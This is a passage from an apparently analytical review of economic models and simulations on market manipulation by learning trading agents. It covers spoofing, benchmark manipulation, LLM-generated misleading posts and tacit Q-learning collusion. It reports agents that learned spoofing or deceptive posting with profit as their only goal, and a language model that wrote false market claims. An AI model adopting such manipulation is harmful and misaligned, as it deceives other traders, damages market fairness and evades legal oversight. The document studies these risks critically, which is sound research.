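where β is the share of traders who spoof, γ is the chance that an honest trader cancels and α is the share of traders who are informed. With the numbers above, this is 0.737. The market maker therefore charges 0.737 × 107 + 0.263 × 100, or about 105.16, and the spoofer saves 1.84 dollars.

The market maker gives the discount even though the order was probably false. If it ignored cancelled orders, it would charge 107, and a competitor could undercut that price and still break even. The false order costs the spoofer nothing because it never fills, whereas buying and reselling shares normally loses money. The model leaves out real spoofers' risk that someone will accept the false order.

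Williams and Skrzypacz compared this market with one where the same traders cannot spoof. With spoofing, cancelled orders reveal less about the share's value, so prices are further from it on average. Informed traders keep their advantage over market makers for longer, and market makers protect themselves with wider spreads. In the illustration, when the share is worth 110, customers' average selling price in the second round falls from 96.90 to 95.60, while their average buying price falls only from 107.70 to 107.50, so the gap widens from 10.80 to 11.90. Prices also become more volatile, because false orders push them away from the share's value before they come back.

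The amount of spoofing depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and on how many traders are informed. If the expected penalty is 2 dollars a share, the paper's formula implies that nobody spoofs when 20 per cent of traders are informed, because orders barely move the price. About 27 per cent of traders spoof when 60 per cent are informed, but only 14 per cent do when 90 per cent are informed, because informed traders all trade in the same direction and a reversal looks suspicious. AI that makes traders better informed could therefore increase or reduce spoofing, depending on how many are already informed.

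Honest cancellations have a clearer effect, since halving them in this example would halve the number of spoofers. Williams and Skrzypacz see this as a drawback of high-frequency trading, because firms that constantly cancel orders for innocent reasons make false orders look normal. AI agents that revise their orders many times a second would probably have the same effect. Spoofers can also place the false order in one asset and trade another whose value is correlated with it, though the price then moves less.

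### The argument that manipulators make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulation can make prices more accurate in prediction markets, where people bet on events and others use the price as a forecast. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, perhaps to influence a policy, and will lose money to get it there. Other traders don't know the target, but if they expect the manipulator to favour a high price on average, they can allow for that. The rest of the manipulator's trading is unpredictable and unrelated to value, like the orders of noise traders. Informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense, which encourages more people to become informed.

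A standard version of Kyle's model with several insiders illustrates this, though the calculation isn't from Hanson and Oprea's paper. With the numbers used earlier, a lone insider makes 25,000 dollars on average. Suppose anyone can learn the share's value by spending 12,000 dollars on research. If two people did so, each would make only about 11,800 dollars before research costs, so only one does. The standard deviation of the gap between the price and the share's value is then about 7.07 dollars.

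If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the standard deviation of the uninformed orders from 5,000 to 10,000 shares, all these profits double. Three people can then do the research and make about 14,400 dollars each before costs, and the typical error falls to 5 dollars. The improvement comes entirely from the two new researchers, because a lone insider would trade twice as much and leave the price exactly as accurate as before.

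In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson grants that any particular purchase by a manipulator can raise the price. His claim is about the average over everything manipulators might want, when other traders know manipulators may be present, and he writes that this "isn't an absolute guarantee".

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 laboratory experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested part of the argument. Volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay, and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions, certain traders received a bonus based on the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation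 was ineffective.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, a later experiment by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added observers who had to forecast the asset's value from the market alone. Some traders earned a bonus when observers predicted a target unrelated to the true value. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. Both experiments support the claim that traders can see through a bias. Neither tests whether manipulators' losses pay for research, because participants received their information for free.

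Deck and colleagues then designed an experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight traders each had 300 units of money and a clue about the asset that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. He knew the true value and was paid only according to how badly observers misjudged it, so trading losses did not reduce his pay. Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. It was 0.59 when the ordinary traders received the extra money instead, so the larger amount of money did not cause the collapse. Each version of the experiment had only one session, but the collapse is hard to dismiss. Unfilled bids and asks remained informative, because the manipulators mostly affected completed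 trades.

Hanson and Oprea's argument fails here because the manipulator knew the truth and traded to conceal it, so his orders were not noise. The other traders also could not collect more information, however profitable it would have been, and had too little money to outbid him. How traders learn also affects price accuracy. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated large bettors with biased views and found that they could move prices temporarily. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other bettors copied one another and learned slowly.

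A more important limitation for AI trading agents is that Hanson and Oprea's manipulator loses money on trades. An agent rewarded for profit will accept such losses only if it earns more elsewhere. Their argument fits the trader who pushes up a share price to collect on cash-settled contracts well, because he overpays for the shares and informed traders can profit by selling to him. It doesn't cover spoofing, because false orders that never fill cause the spoofer no losses that could pay for other traders' research.

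Even a manipulator who really trades may profit. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, used a robot that bought shares early in each round and sold them later, whatever the price. Deck and colleagues report that it raised average prices only when the asset had a low value and some of the human traders knew this. The robot still made money, while both informed and uninformed human traders lost money.

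### Whether competition spreads manipulation or removes it

Competition for returns could push every firm towards deception, because a firm that refuses will earn less than its rivals. This happens in Williams and Skrzypacz's model if there are no penalties. An honest buyer pays 107 while spoofers pay 105.16, so every trader who can spoof does.

But the advantage shrinks as more traders spoof. With the same numbers, the first spoofer would save 7 dollars a share, because the market maker would treat the cancelled order as genuine. Once all 30 per cent of traders who could spoof are doing it, each saves only 1.84 dollars. An expected penalty above 7 dollars a share therefore prevents all spoofing. Between 1.84 and 7 dollars, some of these traders spoof and others don't, and both groups do equally well once the penalty is included. Competition pushes all of them into spoofing only if enforcement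 is so weak that the expected penalty is below 1.84 dollars.

Fines for spoofing can arrive years later, so investors who chase recent returns could lead firms to spoof even when it is unprofitable in the long run. Rival manipulators may also help each other. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) presents a model in which the learning algorithms of two market makers can come to coordinate their manipulation.

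A more hopeful claim is that well-informed rivals remove the profit from manipulation. Rivals who know what a share is worth will sell as soon as a manipulator pushes its price too high. In the Kyle example, adding insiders brings the price closer to the share's value. In Arnold and Brunner's model, speculators stop the price from overshooting by selling early to momentum traders.

However, well-informed traders sometimes manipulate prices. An insider who will trade many times can gain by first trading in the wrong direction, which loses a little money but hides what he knows. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2004) found that insiders do this in every equilibrium if there are enough rounds of trading and other market participants aren't sure whether an insider exists. *Asset price manipulation with several traders* (Walther, 2012) found that as the number of such insiders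 grows, each has less effect on the price and so manipulates less. But their combined manipulation can slow other participants' learning more than when there are fewer insiders.

What the rivals know also matters. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) models "information seekers" who have no direct knowledge of a company and infer its value from prices, trading volumes and rumours. When an insider buys, they cannot tell whether he has good news or is trying to drive up the price and sell. When there are more information seekers, they compete harder for shares, so a manipulator can charge them more. Adding information seekers can therefore make manipulation more common and prices less accurate, even though they behave rationally. In a related model by Chakraborty and Yılmaz, insiders have many competing followers who know less than the insider but more than the market maker.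 These followers profit from copying the insider's trades, which gives him another reason to mislead them.

Hanson and Oprea reach the opposite conclusion largely because the traders they add learn about the asset itself. An AI agent that analyses a company's accounts is more like one of their informed traders, while an agent that trades on price patterns and social media posts is more like one of Aggarwal and Wu's information seekers. Adding agents of the second kind would make a market more competitive but also easier to manipulate.

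### Distorting how a rival learns

A firm may also be able to exploit the way its rivals learn. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, study a few firms that sell competing products rather than shares. The firms don't know how customers will react to a price, so each one raises and lowers its price slightly in a regular cycle, checks how its profit responds, and gradually moves the price in the more profitable direction.

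A firm that knows the rhythm of a rival's price changes can mislead the rival by changing its own price in the same rhythm. Suppose the rival would lose ten sales by raising its price by a dollar, but loses only four because the deceiver raises its price at the same time. The rival then underestimates how much higher prices reduce its sales and charges too much, which sends business to the deceiver. If the deceiver instead lowers its price whenever the rival raises its own, and raises it whenever the rival cuts, the rival ends up charging too little.

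The deceiver has to know how often and how far the rival varies its price. It then adjusts how strongly it copies the rhythm of the rival's price changes until its profit reaches a chosen target. In an example with three firms, this raised the deceiver's profit from 951 to 1,200 and significantly raised the victim's price. A firm with a more popular product has more power to deceive, because its price has more effect on its rivals' sales.

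The victim's algorithm cannot suspect a deceptive rival, because it is built to treat every change in profit as a result of its own price. Varying that price at random times would probably help, since the deceiver could no longer predict the timing. Tang and colleagues wrote the deception into the algorithm, so the model is weak evidence that firms would start deceiving rivals by themselves. Financial markets also have many more participants, whose orders could obscure the copied signal. Still, a market maker that learned its best spread through small regular experiments could have the same weakness.

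### Transfers and social losses

A loss to one trader is often a gain to another, as with the spoofers' discount. An honest buyer who arrives after a genuine cancelled sale would pay 100 if nobody spoofed, but pays 105.16 when others do. Across all such buyers, the extra cost exactly equals what the spoofers save, so the discount moves money between traders, perhaps unfairly, without changing the total.

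Society as a whole loses when manipulation deters people from making worthwhile trades. Williams and Skrzypacz's customers trade however wide the spread is, so in their model a wider spread only moves money between traders, but real customers can choose not to trade. Suppose someone who needs cash would be $5.50 better off by selling a share at its expected value. Selling costs her half the spread, so she sells when the spread is $10.80 and the cost is $5.40, but not when the spread is $11.90 and the cost is $5.95. If she doesn't sell, she loses the benefit of the sale and nobody else receives it. In *Spoofing and its Regulation* (2022), law professors Fox and Guan and Glosten, an economist behind the 1985 model of the spread, conclude that spoofing is socially undesirable.

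Misleading prices can also cause bad investment decisions. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, a speculator's misleading sales can lead a manager to cancel a worthwhile project, whose value is then lost rather than transferred to the speculator. A spoof that distorts a price for less than a second is unlikely to have this effect, since managers don't make investment decisions that quickly. Its main harm to society is probably the wider spread.

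More accurate prices also cost money. In the Kyle example, the manipulator's presence reduced the typical error from 7.07 dollars to 5, but two more people each had to spend 12,000 dollars on research. The manipulator's trading losses covered this spending, so the informed traders were no worse off. For everyone else, the research was worth its cost only if someone used the more accurate price to make a better decision.

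## Simulations in which one learning agent finds manipulation

The models above show when misleading other traders is profitable, but not whether a program rewarded only for profit would learn to do it by itself. Researchers have tested this by putting a single learning agent into a simulated market where manipulation is profitable. How much each experiment proves depends largely on how much of the manipulation its designer built in.

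### Early spoofing experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds almost all of the manipulation into its model. The market is a grid of six cells, each representing a different holding of two contracts whose prices are rising. The trader tries to reach the most profitable cell. Each move is a purchase or sale of a contract and takes one point off the trader's score. One cell is off limits because too few people are trading the relevant contract, so an honest trader has to go around it. A spoofer can move this obstacle to another cell, because in the model a false order always attracts other traders.

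Spoofing was the best action in one corner of the grid, where a spoofer needed two moves to reach the goal and an honest trader needed four. In most other cells, spoofing did exactly as well as honest trading. When the researchers raised the penalty for every manipulative action to 4.53 points, honest actions became the best choice in every cell. Making false orders work only half the time, or one time in ten, removed spoofing from some cells but not all.

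In this experiment, a computer worked out the best action in each cell from the complete rules of the market, including the rule that spoofing works, so no agent learned anything by trading. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might not have been the best choice in a different grid. The result shows that a profit-maximiser will spoof if spoofing is cheap and it already knows its effect, which is not very surprising.

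Later experiments left more for the agent to work out. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many plans, keeps the most successful and varies them. In an artificial market with momentum traders, the algorithm arrived at a pump and dump.

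Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, did the same for spoofing with a reinforcement-learning agent. The simulated stock market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of the share's value and 10 high-frequency traders who forecast short-term price changes from the order book. The agent had six possible actions:

- buy shares at the current price
- offer to buy shares slightly below the current price
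- replace that offer with a new one after the price has moved
- cancel all unfilled orders
- sell all its shares
- do nothing

The agent chose between its possible actions using the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it owned shares and whether selling them now would meet its profit target. Its reward was the gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

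None of these actions is manipulative by itself, but an agent is spoofing if it buys shares, bids below the current price, and then sells and cancels its bids once the high-frequency traders have reacted. Byrd, whose main aim was to train agents not to do this, reports that the agent discovered spoofing on its own and that it was the most profitable strategy.

This is much better evidence than the grid, because the false orders worked only through the reactions of other traders. But before training the agent, Byrd confirmed with a handwritten strategy that spoofing could make money using the actions and information the agent would have. With six actions and a handful of conditions, the agent would probably find spoofing eventually by random trial and error. It could also easily cancel a bid before anyone filled it, because its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the high-frequency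 traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to spoof without being told to, but not how likely it is to find spoofing among the far larger number of strategies available in a real market.

### Whether other traders keep reading the order book

Spoofing depends on traders who use the order book. Byrd tested a hand-written spoofer over 1,160 simulated days and found that the high-frequency traders lost money to it, and that larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The other 1,000 traders did slightly better with the spoofer present, presumably because the high-frequency traders had been profiting at their expense. Byrd's traders could not change their strategies. Traders who could would probably stop using the book if they kept losing this way.

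In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the spoofer follows a fixed script, but the other traders can choose whether to read the order book. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether an agent would discover spoofing. Traders who ignore the book set their prices at a random distance from their own estimate of the share's value. Those who read it use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid at each price is to succeed, then choose the bid with the highest expected gain.

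The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a false order misleads them. A trader who thinks a share is worth 105 is deciding whether to bid 100 or 102. The trader remembers six orders that count as evidence that a bid of 100 would succeed and four unfilled bids that count against it, which gives a 60 per cent chance of success. For a bid of 102, the numbers are nine and one, or 90 per cent. The expected gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3.00 from bidding 100 and 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 from bidding 102, so the trader bids 100. Now a spoofer places an order to buy 200 shares at 101. Once it has gone unfilled for long enough, it counts as 200 failed bids. These also count against a bid of 100, because anyone unwilling to sell at 101 would be unwilling to sell at 100. The estimated chance of success at 100 therefore falls to 6/210, or about 3 per cent. The estimate for 102 doesn't change, so the trader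 now bids 102.

Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy. Without a spoofer, traders preferred to read the order book in a range of markets, which made prices more accurate and increased the traders' combined gains. A spoofer added to these markets could push prices in the direction it wanted. When the traders could adapt to the spoofer, fewer of them read the book, but some still did because it contained enough genuine information to be useful. The spoofer reduced the traders' combined gains, though reading the book remained beneficial overall. This agrees with Williams and Skrzypacz's result that spoofing can persist even when everyone expects it.

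The spoofer's profit also depends on how liquid the market is. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to a similar simulation and varied how closely its orders clustered around the asset's value. The simulation had 24 ordinary traders, half of whom read the order book. The spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid and offered one unit for sale. In one version, it used reinforcement learning over 2,500 simulated sessions to learn what price to ask for that unit. This agent learned how to profit from spoofing, but it did not learn to spoof, because the false bid was scripted.

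Spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets, and it did less harm to other traders. The best fixed asking price found by search was 10 ticks (the smallest possible price steps) above the estimated value in the most liquid market, but 140 ticks above it in the least liquid one. This is partly because the market maker's own offers to sell are evidence that low bids can succeed, which counteracts the false bid. The market maker also undercuts the spoofer, so a buyer willing to pay the spoofer's price will reach the market maker's cheaper offers first.

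Gu and colleagues also found that spoofers earned more when they could revise their orders more often. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that could do so about every 50 time steps earned 34.5 per cent more than one that could do so about every 167. In the least liquid market, it earned 12.6 per cent more. Slower spoofers also had more of their false bids filled.

In the simulations by Wang, Gu and their colleagues, the spoofer misleads programs that estimate probabilities with a fixed formula. These programs can read the order book less often, but they don't learn to recognise suspicious orders. A trader who noticed that one account kept cancelling large bids would be harder to mislead.

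### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

An agent can also lose money on its trades deliberately, because it holds contracts whose payoff depends on the price. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated this in a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the average price of all trades in the session, and the manipulator's payoff was

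payoff = trading profit + ψ × benchmark,

where ψ (psi) is its position in the benchmark, either 40 or −40. With ψ at 40, every one-point rise in the benchmark earned it 40 points.

Suppose there are 20 trades in a session and the manipulator overpays by 2,500 points in two of them. This costs 5,000 points. It also raises the average price by 5,000 / 20 = 250 points, which earns 10,000 on the benchmark position. In this simplified calculation, overpaying is profitable whenever the manipulator's position is larger than the number of trades in the session. (The trades are invented, but the size of the position comes from the experiment.)

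The asset was worth about 100,000 points on average, and the manipulator could shift its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points. Every type of market tested had an equilibrium in which it chose 2,500. It made less from trading but more in total, counting its benchmark position. Ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator bought from them at inflated prices or sold to them too cheaply, so they had no reason to avoid it. Whoever held the other side of the benchmark position would bear the loss. The combined gains from trading the asset fell, because the manipulator was in effect paying people to make trades that weren't otherwise worthwhile.

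This manipulator could only choose among five settings of a fixed rule. The successor study, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), also used strategies generated by reinforcement learning. The manipulator again lost money on its trades but gained more from the benchmark. Gu and colleagues cite Shearer's work to illustrate that such agents can find manipulative practices with profit as their only goal, which is awkward for laws that require intent.

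The experiment is better evidence that agents learn to manipulate prices than that they learn to mislead traders. The ordinary traders rely on their own estimates of value and infer nothing from the manipulator's orders. The benchmark moves because the manipulator's trades are part of the average.

### A trader that sets the tone of social media posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading agent a more direct way to mislead others. The simulation replayed every recorded Nasdaq order for eight stocks and one fund on five days, for a total of 45 "stock-days". The learning trader acted about every 30 seconds, when it saw its own holdings, its unfilled orders and a series of order book snapshots. It then chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood score between −1 and 1. It could hold or owe at most 1,000 shares at any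 time. The program translated the mood score into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to a small language model, Llama 3.2, which wrote a social media post in that tone about the latest orders.

The trader's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Nobody told the trader to influence anyone, and it had no information about what the mood setting did.

It could mislead a second program, the follower, which read a random sample of recent posts about once a minute. Another language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and the follower traded in the direction of the strongest sentiment. Llama had written most of the posts in the feed in advance, based on the recorded orders.

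Byrd ran the learning trader alone, then with the follower but without posting, and finally with both the follower and the posts. The table gives its mean profit per stock-day in dollars:

| Stock or fund | Alone | Follower, no posts | Follower and posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 385 | 570 | 893 |
| AMD | 837 | 437 | 1,200 |
| Amazon | 763 | 773 | 1,086 |
| Google | 506 | 742 | 299 |
| Intel | 18 | 95 | 117 |
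| Nvidia | 1,040 | 751 | 1,273 |
| Palantir | 137 | 33 | −15 |
| S&P 500 fund | 814 | 568 | 1,032 |
| Tesla | 164 | 826 | 1,344 |
| Average | 518 | 533 | 803 |

Posting raised the average by about 50 per cent, from $533 to $803, and the trader did better in seven of the nine cases. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its posts to make the follower trade to its advantage.

The follower's results don't fit this explanation very well. It made $10.91 per stock-day when it traded alone, lost $17.30 when the learning trader joined without posting, and lost $19.75 when the learning trader also posted. The posts therefore earned the learning trader about $270 but cost the follower only about $2.50, so nearly all of the gain must have come from somewhere else.

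The learning trader's profit could have come from the recorded orders. If an optimistic post makes the follower buy up the cheapest offers, the next recorded purchase fills at a higher price, and the learning trader may be the seller. The people who placed the recorded orders can't react, because the simulation only replays what they did. In a live market, they might have noticed that the price was too high and stopped buying.

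But the posts probably didn't move prices this much. Llama's ready-made posts came from about 100 orders a minute, while the learning trader added about two posts a minute. Byrd doesn't say how many posts the follower sampled, or whether the trader's posts were always included. If every post was equally likely to be sampled, only about one in fifty sampled posts would have come from the trader, which would rarely change the follower's decisions.

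The spread of results suggests another explanation, one that doesn't require any follower to be misled. In seven of the nine cases, the trader's best result with posting was within 7 per cent of its best result without it. The bad results improved far more. The 25th-percentile result was an average loss of $783 without posts and $45 with them. Several of the best results are round numbers, such as $690.00 for Palantir, which a trader would make by holding 1,000 shares while the price moved 69 cents. Much of the profit therefore probably came from betting on the right direction for the day, which the agent happened to do more often in the posting experiment.

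Chance could account for the difference. Each experiment had 180 runs, and results for a single stock commonly varied by $1,500 to $2,700 around their mean. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about $197, calculated from Byrd's tables. A gap of $270 or more in either direction would then arise by luck about one time in six. Both experiments used the same days, so comparing them day by day could be more precise, but Byrd reports only totals for each stock. The table shows how large the fluctuations are, with Tesla's mean rising by $662 when the follower joined the market, before the trader had posted anything.

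Byrd also tested the trader on the same hour of trading that it had practised on five times, which gave it an unusual advantage. When it traded alone, its average profit fell from $518 in the practised hour to about $20 in a half-hour later the same day. He reports results with the follower only for practised hours, so they don't show whether the trader learned a way of posting orders that would work on a new day.

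The follower couldn't learn, so it kept following the feed even though it lost money on average. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning agent, which could show how much manipulation it takes before readers ignore the posts. A useful control would be to have the trader post as before, but with the mood chosen at random. If its profit stayed near $800, the choice of mood was not the cause of the profit. Byrd doesn't report how often the trader posted optimistically while selling, the pattern that would distinguish a pump and dump from an honest tip.

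Many of the posts contained false statements. In one, the language model accused other traders of a pump and dump and wrote that someone had sold 10,000 shares in minutes, which had not happened. The trading agent chose only the mood of the posts and could not process their text, while the language model had no stake in the trades. A system like this could publish profitable false statements even though no single part of it both interprets the posts and profits from them.

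The experiment shows that such a system is easy to build. Its average result is what one would expect if the agent had learned to manipulate the follower, but this is weak evidence that it did. Byrd returned to the subject in *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), a paper for a conference in Singapore on AI in finance.

### Exploiting a flaw in the price rule

In the most recent of these experiments, which has no other traders, Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit the flaw that Huberman and Stanzl described, in which an order's lasting price impact is not proportional to its size. In the simulated market, an order ten times as large has only about 26 per cent more lasting impact, so a round trip can make money unless the orders are so large that their temporary impact cancels the profit.

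The agent traded over 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. It was given the time, its holdings and the current price, but not how orders affected the price. After 500 practice sessions, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

Whether this was profitable depended on how much the price also moved at random. In a fairly calm market and a very calm one, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, on average about a fifth of what an optimiser that knew the full price rule made. Tsaknaki and colleagues also compared the agent with a statistical method that knew the form of the price rule but had to estimate its parameters from data. With 500 simulated orders, that method lost money in both markets. With 5,000, it did worse than the agent in the fairly calm market and better in the very calm one. So an agent may find a profitable manipulation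 before its developers have enough data to work out that one exists.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the agent was rewarded for buying itself. At each step it received the price times the number of shares it bought, minus a cost for large orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the direction of its trades to this reward, and when they reversed the sign of the price-times-shares term, the agent sold first instead. An agent that had learned only to keep buying, and then had to sell everything at the end, would have produced the same profitable pattern. The simulated agent's orders did become smaller during training, which suggests that it also learned something about trading costs.

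Neither the agent nor the optimiser that knew the whole price rule made a significant profit in the most volatile market. Of the three markets, only this one had a volatility taken from real data, on Microsoft shares in April 2018. The markets in which manipulation was profitable had less than a fifth of that volatility.

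## Simulations in which several learning agents move prices together

Each experiment above had a single agent looking for a profitable way to manipulate. Adding more learning agents could make manipulation harder, because well-informed rivals can spoil it by selling early, as in Arnold and Brunner's model. It could also make manipulation easier, because rivals that meet repeatedly might learn to cooperate, as the two market makers in García Arenas's model do. The finance economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied groups of learning agents in two papers. In the first, the agents keep their profits high by trading less. In the second, they push a price past the asset's fundamental value and sell to momentum traders.

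### Why informed traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses a version of Kyle's market with several informed traders, who all know what the asset is worth. A new asset comes up for trade in each round. The market also has noise traders, a market maker and "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without trying to infer anything from the price.

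As an invented example, suppose there are two informed traders. The share is usually worth 100 dollars but is worth 110 this time, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by a dollar. Leaving out random orders, the outcomes are:

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 3,333 each | 106.67 | 11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | 105.00 | 12,500 each |
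| One holds back, one cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | 106.25 | 9,375 and 14,063 |

When the traders compete, each ignores that its purchases make the other's more expensive. Each would earn 12.5 per cent more if both held back. But if one holds back, the other can earn even more by cheating, so collusion requires something that deters both from cheating. Dou and colleagues note that experiments with people have found communication important for collusion, and sometimes necessary. Their agents could not communicate, so an investigator would find no messages between them.

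### How Q-learning works

The agents learn by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every state of the market and a column for every action. Each entry is the agent's estimate of its total profit, now and in later rounds, if it takes that action in that state and then keeps choosing the actions that look best. The state contains little more than recent asset values and the last price.

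In each round, the agent finds the row for the current state and usually takes the action with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks an action at random instead, in case a better one exists. Random choices become rarer during training and eventually stop. The agent then receives its profit, sees the next state and changes the one entry it used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the next state).

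Here α, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ is how much a dollar in the next round is worth today.

Suppose that α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and the share is worth 110. The agent's table has 240,000 dollars for buying 3,750 shares and 239,000 for buying 2,500, so it buys 3,750. The other informed trader buys 2,500, and noise traders happen to buy 5,000. The price rises to 111.25, and the agent loses $1.25 a share, or about 4,690 dollars. If the best entry in the next state is 240,000, the new entry for buying 3,750 shares is

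0.9 × 240,000 + 0.1 × (−4,690 + 0.95 × 240,000) = 238,331.

This is less than 239,000, so the next time the agent is in the same state, it will buy only 2,500 shares.

### Punishment and bad luck

Dou and colleagues found that their agents held back for one of two reasons, depending on the market.

When there is little noise and many investors are insensitive to information, the agents learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously while the price stays near the level they expect, and aggressively after it moves too far from that level. Suppose that noise traders typically move the price by only 50 cents and that the trigger is a price of 106. If both informed traders hold back, the price is usually close to 105, and random orders set off the trigger about 2 per cent of the time. If one cheats, the price is usually close to 106.25, and the trigger goes off about 69 per cent of the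 time. The cheat makes a one-time gain of about 1,560 dollars but loses about 1,390 dollars in each later round of ordinary competition, so a few rounds of this punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The information-insensitive investors are necessary for this. In Kyle's original market, reducing the noise doesn't make cheating easier to detect, because market makers respond by moving the price further for each share. Random orders still move the price by about the same amount, 5 dollars in the running example. When information-insensitive investors absorb most of the orders, price impact depends much less on noise. Dou and colleagues proved that price triggers cannot sustain collusion between fully rational traders if there is too much noise or if prices are too efficient.

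In those markets the agents held back anyway, because of a bias in how they learn. In the Q-learning example, the agent gave up on buying 3,750 shares after one unlucky round, although the larger order would have earned more on average. It now updates only the entry for 2,500 shares, so it won't discover its mistake unless it tries the larger order again at random. But if good luck makes an entry too high, the agent keeps choosing that action, and further experience brings the entry back down.

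This bias is mainly against large orders because luck affects them more. A purchase of 5,000 shares by noise traders costs an agent $18,750 on an order for 3,750 shares but $12,500 on an order for 2,500. More training doesn't remove the bias if the forgetting rate, α, stays the same. When α is 0.1, the latest 22 tries of an action account for about 90 per cent of its entry, however many tries came before.

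In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, remarks published by the European Central Bank, Goldstein calls the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the biased learning "artificial stupidity". He reports that the agents colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. The extra profit comes mainly from information-insensitive investors with price triggers, and from noise traders with biased learning.

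In both cases, Dou and colleagues found that the market became less liquid and prices became less informative. In the example, the price of a share worth 110 reaches 106.67 when the traders compete but only 105 when they collude. Kyle's original model gives a sense of how large these effects could be. If two insiders act as one instead of competing, the typical gap between price and value rises from about $5.80 to $7.10, and the effect of a 1,000-share order on the price rises from 94 cents to a dollar. Dou and colleagues describe their own simulations as qualitative, so the direction of their results matters more than the size.

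Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such agents punish cheating. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one round, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning agents had gone 86 per cent of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, but the rival didn't react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Agents that counted only the current round's profit, and so had no reason to fear punishment, held back even more than a cartel would. The effect disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the agents' value estimates for actions they had not taken.

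When there was very little noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors. But it suggests that learned punishment among traders requires fairly special conditions, and that biased learning is the more common reason for high profits.

Neither form of collusion misleads anyone. Each agent buys when it knows the share is underpriced, so its orders move the price toward the share's value, though less far than they would under competition. The extra profit doesn't depend on a false belief either. In Kyle's model, two insiders who act as one earn more than two who compete, even if the market makers know exactly how they trade.

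### Agents that plan a bubble

The second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026), centers on misleading other traders. Its agents can plan, meaning they pursue long-term profit by anticipating how an action now will change the situations they face later.

The Q-learning formula also includes future profits, through ρ. But an ordinary Q-learning agent, which Goldstein calls "reactive", learns about the future only from what has followed its past actions. The planning agents have an additional module that helps them anticipate what comes next. This probably helps a great deal in creating a bubble, because buying an overpriced share is profitable only if someone else later buys it for even more.

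The simulated market contains several informed agents, momentum traders, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but can trade only limited amounts. After good news raises the asset's value, the informed agents buy together until the price exceeds what the news justifies. Momentum traders follow, the informed agents sell, and the price falls back to the fundamental value. The informed agents can also do the reverse, driving a price too low and profiting from its recovery. Goldstein reports that neither competing traders nor reactive Q-learning agents behave like this. According to Dou, the planning agents settle on this strategy without communicating when momentum trading is strong.

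Agents can make more money by coordinating, as the earlier example of momentum traders shows. Those traders buy 600 shares for each dollar of the latest price rise, and one trader who bought 1,000 shares made 500 dollars from them. Suppose instead that two agents each buy 1,000 shares, raising the price from 100 to 102 dollars. The momentum traders then buy 3,000 shares in all, and the price reaches 105. If the agents sell together, the price falls to 103 and each makes 1,000 dollars, twice as much as one could make alone.

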